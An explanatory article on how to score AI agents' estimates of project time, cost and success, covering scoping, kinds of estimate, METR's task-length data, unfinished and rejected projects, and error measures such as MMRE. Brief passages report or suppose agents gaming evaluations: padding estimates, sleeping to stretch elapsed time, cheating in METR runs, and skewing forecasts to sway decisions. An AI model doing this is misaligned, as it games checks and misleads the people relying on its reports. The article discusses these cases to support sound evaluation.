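# Scoring an AI system's estimates of project time, cost and feasibility

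## What scoping a project involves and which part can be checked

Scoping a project means deciding what the work is and estimating what it will take, before the work starts. Suppose a company asks an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and carry out many steps on its own) to move its 200 monthly reports from an old database to a new one. Someone has to decide whether the goal is to have the same reports in a new place or to give managers figures they trust, in which case it might be better to delete half of the reports. Someone also has to define "done", which might include matching totals, the same layout and shutting down the old database for good. The work then has to be divided, either report by report or by moving all the data first. Before agreeing to the project, the company will want to know how long it will take, what it will cost and how likely it is to succeed.

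The estimates of time, cost and success can eventually be compared with the project's actual results, but the choice of question, the definition of "done" and the division of the work have no correct answer to check them against.

### Choices without an answer key

Experienced people treat the first version of a request as provisional. All ten data scientists interviewed for *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling* (2021) questioned their clients about the underlying problem before starting any analysis, and one said there is always a "question under the question". The outcome of that conversation depends on who takes part and what data they have. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a US company that sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. A manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads.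 The business staff decided that a good lead was someone the particular dealer would finance, so the problem became matching people to dealers. But few dealers shared their lending decisions, and the team fell back on credit scores. Because market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, the problem became sorting people into those above and below 500. The models did little better than chance for people close to the line, and the company halted the project.

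Each step was defensible given the data available, but 500 may have been the wrong question. Perhaps the company should have paid dealers for their decisions and waited a year. Nobody can check, because nobody ran that project. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook section *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient called Joyce, who gets the standard treatment and lives another four years. Her doctors never learn that the new surgery would have killed her within one year.

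Different ways of scoping a project are a little easier to compare when AI agents do the work, because their work is easy to repeat. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each model attempt the same 500 coding problems four times. Someone could similarly try two ways of dividing a small job and compare the results. It is harder to see how repetition would settle which question a project should answer, since the results of projects that answer different questions have no common unit. Some jobs, such as moving a company's reports, are also done only once.

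Most tests of agents define "done" before the agent starts. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) explains how to write tasks for Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The description should be so complete that two experts could each write a checking program from it, and any solution that passed one program would pass the other. Bercovich also complains that some proposed tasks turn out to be trivial once they are well specified, which means the missing specification was most of their difficulty. A high score on a well-made benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent can scope a project.

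Dividing the work is somewhat more constrained. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that whoever delegates a task should keep splitting it until someone can verify the outcome of every piece. That rules out some ways of dividing the reports job but allows a great many others.

Researchers who want to grade open choices need a substitute for an answer key. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) accepts several methods for the same problem and ranks them on a continuous measure of merit, which the organisers must set in advance. *SGHA* (2026), on discovering research problems, has judges score each formulation from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, under rules such as a ceiling of 6 on overall quality when the problem statement is vague. Such scores may well reflect quality, but no later event can show that a judge's score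 was wrong.

An estimate can be checked against the outcome, unlike a rating of 8 for the plan. If the agent forecasts 30 hours for the reports and the job takes 52, the forecast was 22 hours short, whatever anyone thinks of the plan. Checking probabilities takes many attempts. One failure does not refute a forecast of an 80% chance of success, but 60 failures in 100 attempts, each with that forecast, would show that the forecasts were too high.

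### The scope has to be fixed first

All of this assumes that someone has already settled the scope. "Thirty hours" is a forecast about a particular job, and if the job changes, comparing the forecast with the outcome is no longer meaningful. Software jobs change constantly. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software Development Effort Estimation* lists the estimation of moving targets among the shortcomings in how the field measures accuracy.

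An estimate can look accurate because the scope changed during the project. Jørgensen, in *How Much Does a Vacation Cost?*, describes a project that went through a major change of scope halfway and met other unexpected problems, yet finished very close to its estimated cost. The team had delivered less than it intended, at lower quality, and the specification was vague enough to permit this. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, describe a similar case from a project one of them worked on, which had about 40 people and an immovable deadline. Changes to one system ran two weeks late, but the team still delivered everything on time and on budget by cutting the testing, so a survey would have recorded the estimate as accurate.

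Added scope can also make an estimate look less accurate than it was. In a Norwegian company that the same researchers studied, one project used 50% more effort than estimated. After they adjusted for functionality added during the project, the overrun was 10%.

An evaluator can correct errors caused by changes in scope by recording the scope at the start and adjusting for whatever changed. But even careful scoring of the estimate won't reveal that the scope was badly chosen. Suppose the agent forecasts that moving all 200 reports will cost $48,000 and spends exactly that, but nobody opens 150 of them. Its estimate was perfect even though most of the money was wasted. An agent that writes its own scope and earns credit for accurate estimates also has some incentive to choose predictable work over useful work.

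Choosing well still depends on good estimates. Tomašev and colleagues describe a procedure in which a delegator draws up several ways to divide a task and obtains estimates of success rate, cost and duration for each before picking one. A record of past accuracy therefore helps in judging one input to scoping, but it doesn't show whether the job was worth doing.

### Estimate, target, commitment and bid

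Even with the scope fixed, people use "estimate" for several different things. McConnell (2006), in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, separates three of them. An estimate predicts the time or money a project will need. A target is what the business would like, such as having a new version ready for a trade show in May. A commitment is a promise to deliver agreed functions, to an agreed standard, on an agreed date, and it may be more cautious or more aggressive than the estimate. A fourth is the bid, the price a contractor offers to win the work. Jørgensen writes in the vacation paper that a bid should ideally be low enough to get the job and high enough to maximise profit.

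One project can have all four at once. Jørgensen's *Communication of software cost estimates* describes a project whose most likely effort is around 100 person-months, with an even chance of staying below roughly 120 and an 85% chance of staying below roughly 140. The most likely figure is the lowest of the three because projects can overrun by far more than they can come in under. Suppose a contractor takes on the reports job, and its possible costs follow the same pattern. The most likely cost is $40,000, with an even chance that $48,000 will be enough and an 85% chance that $56,000 will be. The job ends up costing the contractor $50,000.

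| Figure | Amount | Origin | Beside the actual $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $48,000 | The contractor's even-odds forecast | 4% over |
| Target | $36,000 | What the client has left in this year's budget | 39% over |
| Commitment | $56,000 | The ceiling the project lead promises to the contractor's management | 11% under |
| Bid | $60,000 | The price the contractor offers the client | $10,000 margin |

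None of these figures is a mistake, but an analyst who finds only one of them in the files, labelled "estimate", could report anything from a serious overrun to a sizeable saving.

This happened with real data when Grimstad and colleagues collected figures for "most likely effort" in the Norwegian company, and many of the answers included a safety margin. Projects with true most-likely estimates overran by 11% on average, while projects with a margin in the figure came in 8% under. Without the margin, the second group had also overrun, by about 10%, so the two groups had been about equally good at estimating. An earlier survey by two of the three researchers found that government projects in Norway missed their most-likely estimates by more than private ones did. The survey had not measured budget overruns, but the country's largest morning newspaper turned the finding into a front-page story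 about yearly overruns of six billion kroner, and parliament took up the matter.

Asking people what they mean by an estimate doesn't produce a single answer. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, 423 developers estimated four pieces of work and then chose the description closest to what they had meant. About 37% had given the hours they would need if they met no problems, or no major ones. Another 27% had given the most likely figure, 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5% a figure they were as likely to exceed as not. The remaining 22% found the meaning hard to pin down or meant something else. The answers varied about as widely among colleagues at a single company. A language model that learned about estimates from what such people wrote will presumably give the same mixture of figures, unless the question specifies which one to give.

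### Effort, duration and the other basic terms

Effort is the work put in, usually measured in person-hours for people and in tokens for language models. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and that providers charge for. Duration is the elapsed clock time. Three people who work for two days put in six person-days of effort over a duration of two days. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on tasks for a requested length of time. In 14 of the 158 runs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that they could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept, which increased the duration without adding effort.

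Cost is whatever the work uses up, usually measured in money. For agents, *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an internal budget, mainly the tokens the model generates, from an external budget, the money, time and inventory that the agent's actions commit. An agent that buys warehouse stock might use $2 of tokens to place a $20,000 order, so a cost forecast has to specify which budget it covers.

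A feasibility forecast gives a probability that a defined attempt will succeed within a stated time or cost, such as "a 70% chance of moving all 200 reports, with matching totals, for under $56,000." "This should be doable" is not a feasibility forecast because it includes no probability and no limit on time or cost.

Such probabilities are useful if they have two properties, calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if they match how often attempts succeed, so about 70% of the attempts given a 70% chance should succeed. They discriminate if attempts that succeed get higher probabilities than those that fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both properties on 100 coding tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since replaced by newer models, gave itself an average chance of 99% before starting and succeeded on 22% of the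 tasks. Its forecasts were badly calibrated, and because nearly all of them were close to 100%, they could barely discriminate between successes and failures. Good calibration doesn't ensure discrimination, since a forecaster who answered 22% every time would have been calibrated on those tasks but no help in deciding which ones to give the model.

A reference class is a set of finished projects similar to the one being estimated. For the reports job, it might contain earlier database moves at companies of about the same size. Estimators can use the results of those projects to get a starting figure before they study the details of the new one. This is a natural way to counter the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take even when they know that similar ones ran late.

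### Why delegation depends on estimates

Bai and colleagues point out that users of coding agents learn the cost only when a run ends, and they pay even if it fails. Two runs of the same task can differ by a factor of up to 30 in the tokens they use, so past runs are an unreliable guide. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) considers an employee who wants to know, before launching an agent, how many interactions it will need to succeed, and proposes an upper bound that holds with known reliability. Tomašev and colleagues envisage markets where agents bid for tasks. Forecasts would help decide which agent gets the work, and an agent that habitually underestimates could win jobs it should have lost.

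The agent also needs the forecast. According to *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026), human engineers size up a task quickly, start with a minimal plan and search more widely only if it fails, while many agents gather as much context as they can for any task. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent that cannot estimate its own needs cannot tell when to abandon a hopeless task or ask for more resources. They tested whether such judgements are useful by stopping runs once the model declared success impossible. This saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

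In those experiments, with five models across four environments, agents' success at the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the quality of their estimates. A high success rate is therefore not enough reason for a company to trust an agent's quotes.

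## Defining the forecast and collecting the outcomes

A company that wants to check an agent's quotes has to keep each forecast and, once the work ends, record the time it took, what it cost and whether it succeeded. A forecast of "thirty hours for the reports" is too vague to check. Suppose the agent works for 28 hours, waits three days for a password and leaves some wrong totals that an employee spends 12 hours fixing. The outcome could be 28 hours if only the agent's work counts, 40 with the employee's corrections, or 112 with the wait as well.

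### Writing a forecast that an outcome can settle

Whoever asks for the forecast should fix these details before the work starts. For the reports job, they might look like this:

| Detail | Wording for the reports job |
|---|---|
| Whose work | One agent, with a named model version and named tools; one employee answers its questions |
| Which clock | Elapsed hours from the moment the agent receives the brief until the last report passes its check, including waits |
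| Which costs | Token charges, including those for failed attempts, plus the employee's hours at a fixed rate; no licence fees |
| What counts as done | All 200 reports on the list of 1 March run in the new database, with the same totals as before for the past 12 months |
| Resources assumed | Access to both databases from the first day and a spending limit of $5,000 on tokens |
| Which number | The median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as not |
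| Changes of scope | The employee logs every report that managers add or drop; if they change more than 20 reports, the forecast is void |

The accuracy of a time estimate depends heavily on whose work it describes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared how long outside contractors and the code's maintainers took to make some of the same repairs to code belonging to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes were good enough to use. An estimate of 15 minutes would have been three times the maintainer's actual time and less than a fifth of the contractor's.

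The choice of when to start the clock matters mostly on short tasks. The same researchers watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Starting the clock after the reading could therefore halve the recorded time. An agent's elapsed time also depends on whose servers run the model, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, leaves out agents' exact running times. A forecast in tokens avoids this problem, but it won't help a manager who has to meet a deadline.

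Deciding whether a project is "done" requires a threshold and someone to apply it. For METR's own repairs, the maintainers gave each solution 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 if they could accept it despite small flaws, and 1 if they could accept it as is. One contractor spent 113 minutes on a repair that scored 0.25. Whether that attempt succeeded depends on the evaluator's threshold, and an evaluator who sets the threshold after seeing the result can make almost any forecast look good.

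The request also has to specify which kind of estimate is needed, because companies differ as much as individual developers in what they mean by an estimate. Jørgensen had 42 companies estimate the same two projects and give the chance that the work would exceed their estimate. For the more complex project, 36% of the companies put that chance above 80%, while 13% put it at 40% or lower. Only six companies documented their estimates well enough for a reader to tell which kind they were.

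The median is probably the best number to ask for because it is easy to check. If an agent gives medians for 100 jobs, about 50 should run over. The most likely value can't be checked this way, because the share of projects that exceed it depends on how skewed the possible outcomes are. A company budgeting for many projects should also ask for the mean. A few projects overrun enormously, so the mean cost is usually above the median, and a budget that adds up the medians of 50 projects will tend to be too small.

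Grimstad and colleagues reviewed eight popular software textbooks and 23 papers that reported how accurate real estimates had been. Only one textbook and two papers specified whether "effort estimate" meant the most likely effort, the budget, the price or something else. Nine papers discussed whether the finished work was comparable to the work estimated, and the researchers tried to adjust the actual effort to account for differences in just one. Much of the published record on human accuracy therefore mixes different kinds of numbers.

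The same review recommends keeping the people who prepare a bid out of estimating the most likely effort, so that the wish to win doesn't influence the estimate. With an agent, the company can easily do this by asking for the forecast in a session that contains no budget or target. The review also warns researchers not to assume that people understand a term just because the questionnaire defines it. The company can check an agent's understanding of "median" by asking separately for the chance that the work will exceed its median estimate. The answer should be about 50%, so an agent that answers "70%" has misunderstood the question or contradicted itself.

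Changes of scope are the hardest detail to settle in advance. Grimstad and colleagues suggest dropping a project from the data when nobody can reliably adjust its outcome for what changed. But projects whose scope changed drastically are often the ones that went badly, so dropping them can make the forecaster look more accurate than it was. An evaluator should at least publish how many forecasts it dropped. The person who makes the adjustments should not know the estimate, because they may be tempted to find just enough "added functionality" to explain an overrun. Hiding the estimate from whoever does the work also helps, since people and agents may adjust their pace to match it.

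### Why staying within the estimate is a poor measure

The best-known statistics on software projects count a project as successful if it matches its original estimate. The first CHAOS report, published in 1994 by the Standish Group, a US research firm, put the share of successful projects at only 16%. The *CHAOS Report 2015* still included a "traditional" measure, based on whether projects were on budget, on time and on target. On that measure, 36% of projects succeeded in 2015 and 45% were "challenged". The database held more than 25,000 projects from five years.

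Eveleens and Verhoef argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) that these definitions are misleading because they judge a project's success only by how well people estimated its cost, time and functionality. The definitions would count a useless system that came in under budget as a success, but not a useful one that cost 20% more than planned.

Eveleens and Verhoef also objected that the measure is one-sided. Suppose ten jobs cost $48,000 each. A contractor who estimated $40,000 for each has a success rate of zero, while one who estimated $96,000 has a success rate of 100%, even though the first was wrong by a factor of 1.2 and the second by a factor of 2. Managers who use the success rate as a guide will therefore encourage padding, which Eveleens and Verhoef argue ruins good estimation practice. Finally, they objected that the published averages combine estimates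 from organisations with different, unknown biases, so the averages have no clear meaning. When they applied the definitions to their own collection of 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects, worth hundreds of millions of euros in total, the figures did not reflect how those projects had gone.

An evaluator could repeat the mistake with AI systems by reporting the share of tasks that an agent finished within its estimate. An agent scored this way would soon learn to pad its estimates. The evaluator should instead record the estimate and the outcome as separate numbers, along with whether the result was any good.

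### Where outcomes come from

Time-tracked tickets are the most plentiful source. Software teams record small pieces of work as tickets, often with an estimate and the hours spent, and Anthropic has used such tickets to test its own models' time estimates. The tickets describe real work by people who already know the system. That knowledge shortens the recorded time, but the ticket's text may not mention it. People also enter the hours themselves, so the records may be inaccurate. AI tools have made accurate reporting harder. Some developers told METR (2026) that they struggled to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

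Project archives are the only practical source of outcomes for work that lasts months or years, but Grimstad and colleagues say that organisations typically don't collect the data needed to adjust for changes in scope.

Archives have another problem when the forecaster is a language model, because its training data may include accounts of the project. A model trained on a few newspaper articles about a failed government computer system can recall the overrun instead of estimating it. This kind of leak is worse for estimates than for coding tasks, because the answer is often a single number, which is easier to reproduce than a whole program. Removing the project's name from the description may not help if the other details are distinctive.

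People who build coding benchmarks already worry about leaks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how METR labels tasks in HCAST, one of its collections of software tasks. The labels show whether only METR has seen a task, whether the problem is online, whether the solution is online too, and whether that public solution seems particularly easy to memorise. The contributor points out that these labels depend on trust, since METR could hardly find out if someone had reused a private task elsewhere. Only a task created after the model was built is safe. A test of project estimates can take the same precaution by using projects that ended after the model's training data did and blocking web searches during the test.

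Being this strict leaves far fewer cases. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis with only the fully private HCAST tasks, a METR researcher replied that this kept just 32 of 170 tasks, which alone would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide. It also removed the easy tasks needed to measure older models, and together these effects made the error bars almost seven times as wide. An evaluator with 30 clean projects and 1,000 doubtful ones should probably report results for both. If the model does much better on the old projects than on the new ones, it may well be remembering them.

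Fresh agent runs avoid leaked outcomes, because the outcome doesn't exist until the agent does the work. They can also be repeated. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice it takes at least a week or two, because infrastructure breaks and METR has to look for runs in which the agent cheated.

Running each task several times shows what a good feasibility forecast would have been. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for every task would have been roughly calibrated, but forecasts near 0% or 100% would have been much better for most of the tasks. A single run of each task would have given little idea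 of how much better.

However, agent runs cover a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, most have automatic scoring, and none has a client who changes the brief partway through. An agent's record on them is good evidence about similar tasks but rather weak evidence about the reports job.

### When the ground truth is itself an estimate

Some evaluators compare an AI system's time estimates with a figure for how long the task takes a person. METR's task lengths are an obvious choice, and they show how much judgement can go into such a figure.

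For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts by skilled professionals. They removed failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools, which left 286 successful attempts. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in its successful attempts. For 21 tasks they used researchers' estimates instead, based partly on quality-control runs under looser conditions and partly on the lengths of similar tasks.

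METR acknowledges that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter than they are. If five people attempt a task, and two finish in three hours while three give up after seven, the recorded length is three hours. The bias is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. METR's payment scheme probably made it worse by encouraging contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task that paid better. METR still counted only successes because it couldn't afford enough attempts to measure how the chance of success grows with time, and because many of the human failures seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or missing expertise, which don't apply to models.

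The HCAST contributor adds that METR mostly stopped attempts at eight hours. Only the quick successes would then be recorded, so a task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would get about the same recorded length as one that takes from 1 to 100 hours.

The estimated lengths have different problems. Nobody in METR's timed trials had completed the contributor's own task, so its length came mainly from the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the playtester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor is sure that both were honest, but notes that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

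These errors apparently don't matter much for METR's main purpose, tracking how quickly AI systems improve. The contributor removed all the tasks with estimated lengths and got almost the same trend. Errors in individual tasks matter far more to someone who scores forecasts one at a time. An agent that estimated 9 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task would seem to be off by a factor of 2, even though its estimate might be right.

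The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever times vary, so it can mislead even when it is recorded perfectly. If three people take 1, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary mean is 7. An agent that correctly predicts the average time would seem to overestimate by 75%. METR also warns that its task lengths probably overstate the time an expert would need in an ordinary job, because its contractors have little background on each task. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. An evaluator who uses such figures should mark each one as measured or estimated and report the scores for the two groups separately.

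### Projects that have not finished

METR's dropped failures are an example of a more general problem: slow projects are the last to produce an outcome. Suppose a company starts ten projects on the same day and estimates 30 days for each. Six finish on day 30, and the other four are still running on day 60, when an evaluator checks. If the evaluator counts only the finished projects, the estimates look perfect. But the ten projects have already taken 6 × 30 + 4 × 60 = 420 days in total, so their mean duration will be at least 42 days, and higher the longer the four continue.

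The evaluator knows that each of the four unfinished projects takes more than 60 days. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses that information. Leaving the four out would be wrong, as would treating them as if they had finished on day 60. In the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the analyst takes each time a project finishes and calculates what fraction of the projects running just before then did not finish at that moment. Multiplying these fractions up to a given time gives the share of projects that last longer than that time. Here ten projects were running on day 30 and four of them continued, so the share that lasts beyond day 30 is 0.4.

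The method becomes more useful when projects start on different dates, because it counts each unfinished project for as long as it has been observed. Suppose two of the four slow projects had started later and had run for only 45 days when the evaluator checked. They still count among the ten on day 30, because they had lasted that long, but they drop out of the count after day 45. If one of the other two finishes on day 60, half of the projects still under observation continue, and the share that lasts beyond day 60 is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2.

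In the original example, the median is already known to be 30 days, because six of the ten projects took 30 days and the other four have run longer. This is another reason to ask for medians. The mean depends on an assumption about how long the other four will take. If a running project has the same chance of finishing every day, the best estimate of that chance is 6 completions in 420 project-days, or 1 in 70, and the mean is 70 days. That assumption fits these data badly, since nothing finished in the first 29 days. A different assumption could give 50 days or 200, so an evaluator should be wary of any mean calculated from data with many unfinished projects.

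Feasibility forecasts with a deadline are even easier to settle. A forecast of "a 70% chance of finishing within 30 days" can be settled for all ten projects on day 30, when six have finished and four have not.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator assumes that projects that drop out of view are no slower than those that remain, which is often false. The assumption is reasonable if a project drops out because the study ended, but not if managers cancelled it because it was running late or a contractor gave up because the task was too hard. The evaluator should then count cancellation as a separate outcome and report, for example, that 60% of projects finished by day 60, 15% were still running and managers had cancelled 25%. Cost data can be cut short too. If an agent hits its $20 token limit without finishing, the evaluator should record the task's cost as more than $20, not as $20.

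### Work that never enters the sample

People can also remove work from a study before it starts. This happened when METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial of how AI tools affect experienced developers' speed. In the new study, which began in August 2025, developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The study covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

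METR reports that by then an increasing number of developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned under that condition.

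All of this removes the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Random assignment could not correct for this, because it only balances the tasks that people submit. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, and both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the true benefit and only very weak evidence of its size.

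A test of estimates can fail in the same way if developers choose which jobs an agent should forecast. They may leave out those that seem hopeless or too tedious to track, and the agent's record will then cover only the rest. METR is considering several changes that would help here too, such as shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that participants don't choose. An evaluator who can't control the choice of work can at least take every job from a company's queue between two dates and list those that dropped out.

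### Projects that a forecast stopped

Missing outcomes are hardest to handle when the company uses the forecast to decide which projects go ahead. If an agent gives the reports job a 20% chance of success, the company will probably reject it, and nobody will learn whether 20% was right. An agent can therefore be far too pessimistic and still keep a perfect record, because only its optimistic forecasts get checked.

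Using forecasts to choose between options can also give forecasters a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a project manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B, and the manager pays experts for improving them. One expert believes that the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she says so, the manager hires B, nobody tests her improved forecast for A, and she earns nothing. If she pretends that B's chances are below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and she can expect to be paid for her better forecast. Othman and Sandholm first described this problem in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can reward honesty in such a market if the manager always takes the option that looks best.

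The remedy is to choose partly at random. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), the same researchers prove that experts in such a market have the right incentives only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The manager also has to divide the score by the probability the chosen option had. Suppose a company gives a project it would otherwise reject a 10% chance of approval, and scores the forecast only if the project runs. The forecaster gets ten times the normal score one time in ten, so the expected score is the same as if the project were certain to run. The normal score has to come from a strictly proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for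 every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

The same weights can correct for the missing outcomes of rejected projects. Suppose an agent assesses 100 projects and the company rejects 60, which the agent had given an average 20% chance of success. The company picks 6 of the 60 at random and runs them anyway, and 3 succeed. Each of the 6 represents 10 rejected projects, so an estimated 30 of the 60 would have succeeded. The agent's forecasts implied only 12, so they seem to have been much too low.

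Learning this from six projects cost $288,000, at $48,000 each, and about five of them would have failed if the agent had been right. Even then, 3 successes in 6 attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 12% to 88%, which includes the agent's 20%. Approving fewer projects saves money but gives each one more weight, so a single lucky success can change the result. Chen and colleagues show that if the company pays forecasters according to their scores, its worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of approval approaches zero.

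The company can avoid some of this cost. Chen and colleagues point out that it can see the forecasts before setting each option's chance of being chosen, provided that every option keeps some chance and the scores account for it. For example, it could approve 30% of the borderline projects and 2% of those that look hopeless, so that it spends most of the money where a wrong forecast is most likely to change a decision. Chen and colleagues also analyse a simpler arrangement, in which a single expert only recommends an option and the manager always follows the advice. Under fairly broad conditions, the expert can be paid in a way that makes honest advice the best strategy, without any random choices. But a recommendation contains no probability, so it wouldn't help anyone judge the agent's calibration.

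There is some evidence that learning systems can work with scores of this kind. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) describes simulations in which several agents, each with part of the information, used these scores to learn to make forecasts for a shared decision. However, wrong decisions in these simulations had no real consequences.

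Random approval is most affordable when an agent does the work. A small coding task that the agent predicts it will fail may cost a few dollars in tokens to attempt, and the agent can work in a copy of the company's systems, where a failure does no harm. An evaluator could run a random tenth of the rejected tasks, or all of them. But hardly any company will pay for a two-year project with a staff of 40 to find out whether a forecast of failure was right.

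## Scoring estimates of time and cost

An agent that estimates 30 hours for the reports job and takes 52 is off by 22 hours, by 42% of the actual time, or by a factor of 1.73. Which agent ranks first over a hundred jobs can depend on which of these errors is averaged, because the guess that minimises one kind of average error may do badly on another. An evaluator therefore needs to know which guesses a score favours before using it.

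### Mean relative error

For decades, researchers in software estimation mainly used the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE). They divided the size of each error by the actual outcome and averaged the results:

MMRE = average of |outcome − estimate| / outcome

*A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size* (Stensrud, Foss and colleagues, 2003) calls the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE) the de facto standard for judging predictions about software projects. The 2020 systematic review *Predicting Software Effort from Use Case Points* still reports an average MMRE of about 31.5% for the methods it covers. Businesses also use this kind of error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites three surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents judged forecasts by absolute percentage error.

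MMRE is flawed whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose two projects look identical in advance, but one takes 10 days and the other takes 40.

| Guess for both projects | MMRE | Same errors divided by the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 25 days | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| 40 days | 1.5 | 0.375 |

The guess of 10 days has by far the lowest MMRE, but it leaves the company 30 days short over the two projects. The guess of 25 days gets the total exactly right. Even a guess of zero days has an MMRE of 1, lower than that of any guess above about 27 days.

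Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing Prediction Systems*, explain that an underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, while an overestimate has no upper limit. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, compare two estimates that are both off by 90. An estimate of 100 for a project that takes 10 has a relative error of 900%, but an estimate of 10 for a project that takes 100 has a relative error of only 90%. They find the smaller penalty for underestimates ironic, since real estimates already tend to be too low.

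Gneiting shows that, in general, the guess with the lowest expected relative error is the median of the possible outcomes when each is weighted by one divided by its size. In the example, the 10-day outcome gets four times the weight of the 40-day outcome, so the best guess is 10 days.

Dividing by the estimate instead of the outcome reverses the bias, as the last column of the table shows. It can also change which model scores better on real data. Kitchenham and colleagues fitted several models to a set of software projects from 1979. Ordinary regression had an MMRE of 1.42, much worse than the 0.58 of a method that gives outliers less weight. When they divided by the estimates, ordinary regression scored better, with 0.65 against 0.85.

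The problems with MMRE cast doubt on much of the older research. Foss, Stensrud and colleagues (2003), in *A simulation study of the model evaluation criterion MMRE*, found that MMRE does not always select the best of several competing models. Their 2002 working paper of the same title was blunter, describing 15 to 25 years of conclusions about prediction models as unreliable. Shepperd and MacDonell re-examined a 1997 study that had used MMRE to compare regression with estimates based on similar past projects. When they tested the errors directly, the ranking of the two methods reversed.

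Researchers often report Pred(25), the percentage of estimates within 25% of the outcome, alongside MMRE. It is easy to explain to a manager, but Kitchenham and colleagues point out that an error of 26% lowers the score as much as one of 260%. An agent whose estimates are usually close but occasionally disastrously wrong can therefore score very well.

### Absolute error and standardised accuracy

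The simplest way to avoid these biases is to score the error without dividing it by anything. The mean absolute error is the average of |outcome − estimate|, in hours, dollars or tokens. For the two projects above, it is 15 days whether the estimate is 10, 25 or 40 days. In general, the median has the lowest expected absolute error, so this score suits an evaluator who has asked for medians. An evaluator who has asked for means can use squared error instead.

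Gneiting uses 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price to show that a score can rank forecasters wrongly if it doesn't suit the kind of forecast they make. One forecaster, the expert, knew the process that generated the prices and forecast each day's true mean. Another always forecast 5, and a third always forecast 0.05. The one who always forecast 0.05 had by far the lowest percentage error and narrowly the lowest absolute error (0.96 against the expert's 0.97). The one who always forecast 5 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. The expert came first only on squared error, which suits forecasts of the mean. When she could tailor her forecast to each score, nobody beat her on any of them, but for percentage error that meant forecasting almost zero every day.

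Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters in advance how their estimates will be scored or ask for a specific quantity, such as the median, and use a scoring method that suits it.

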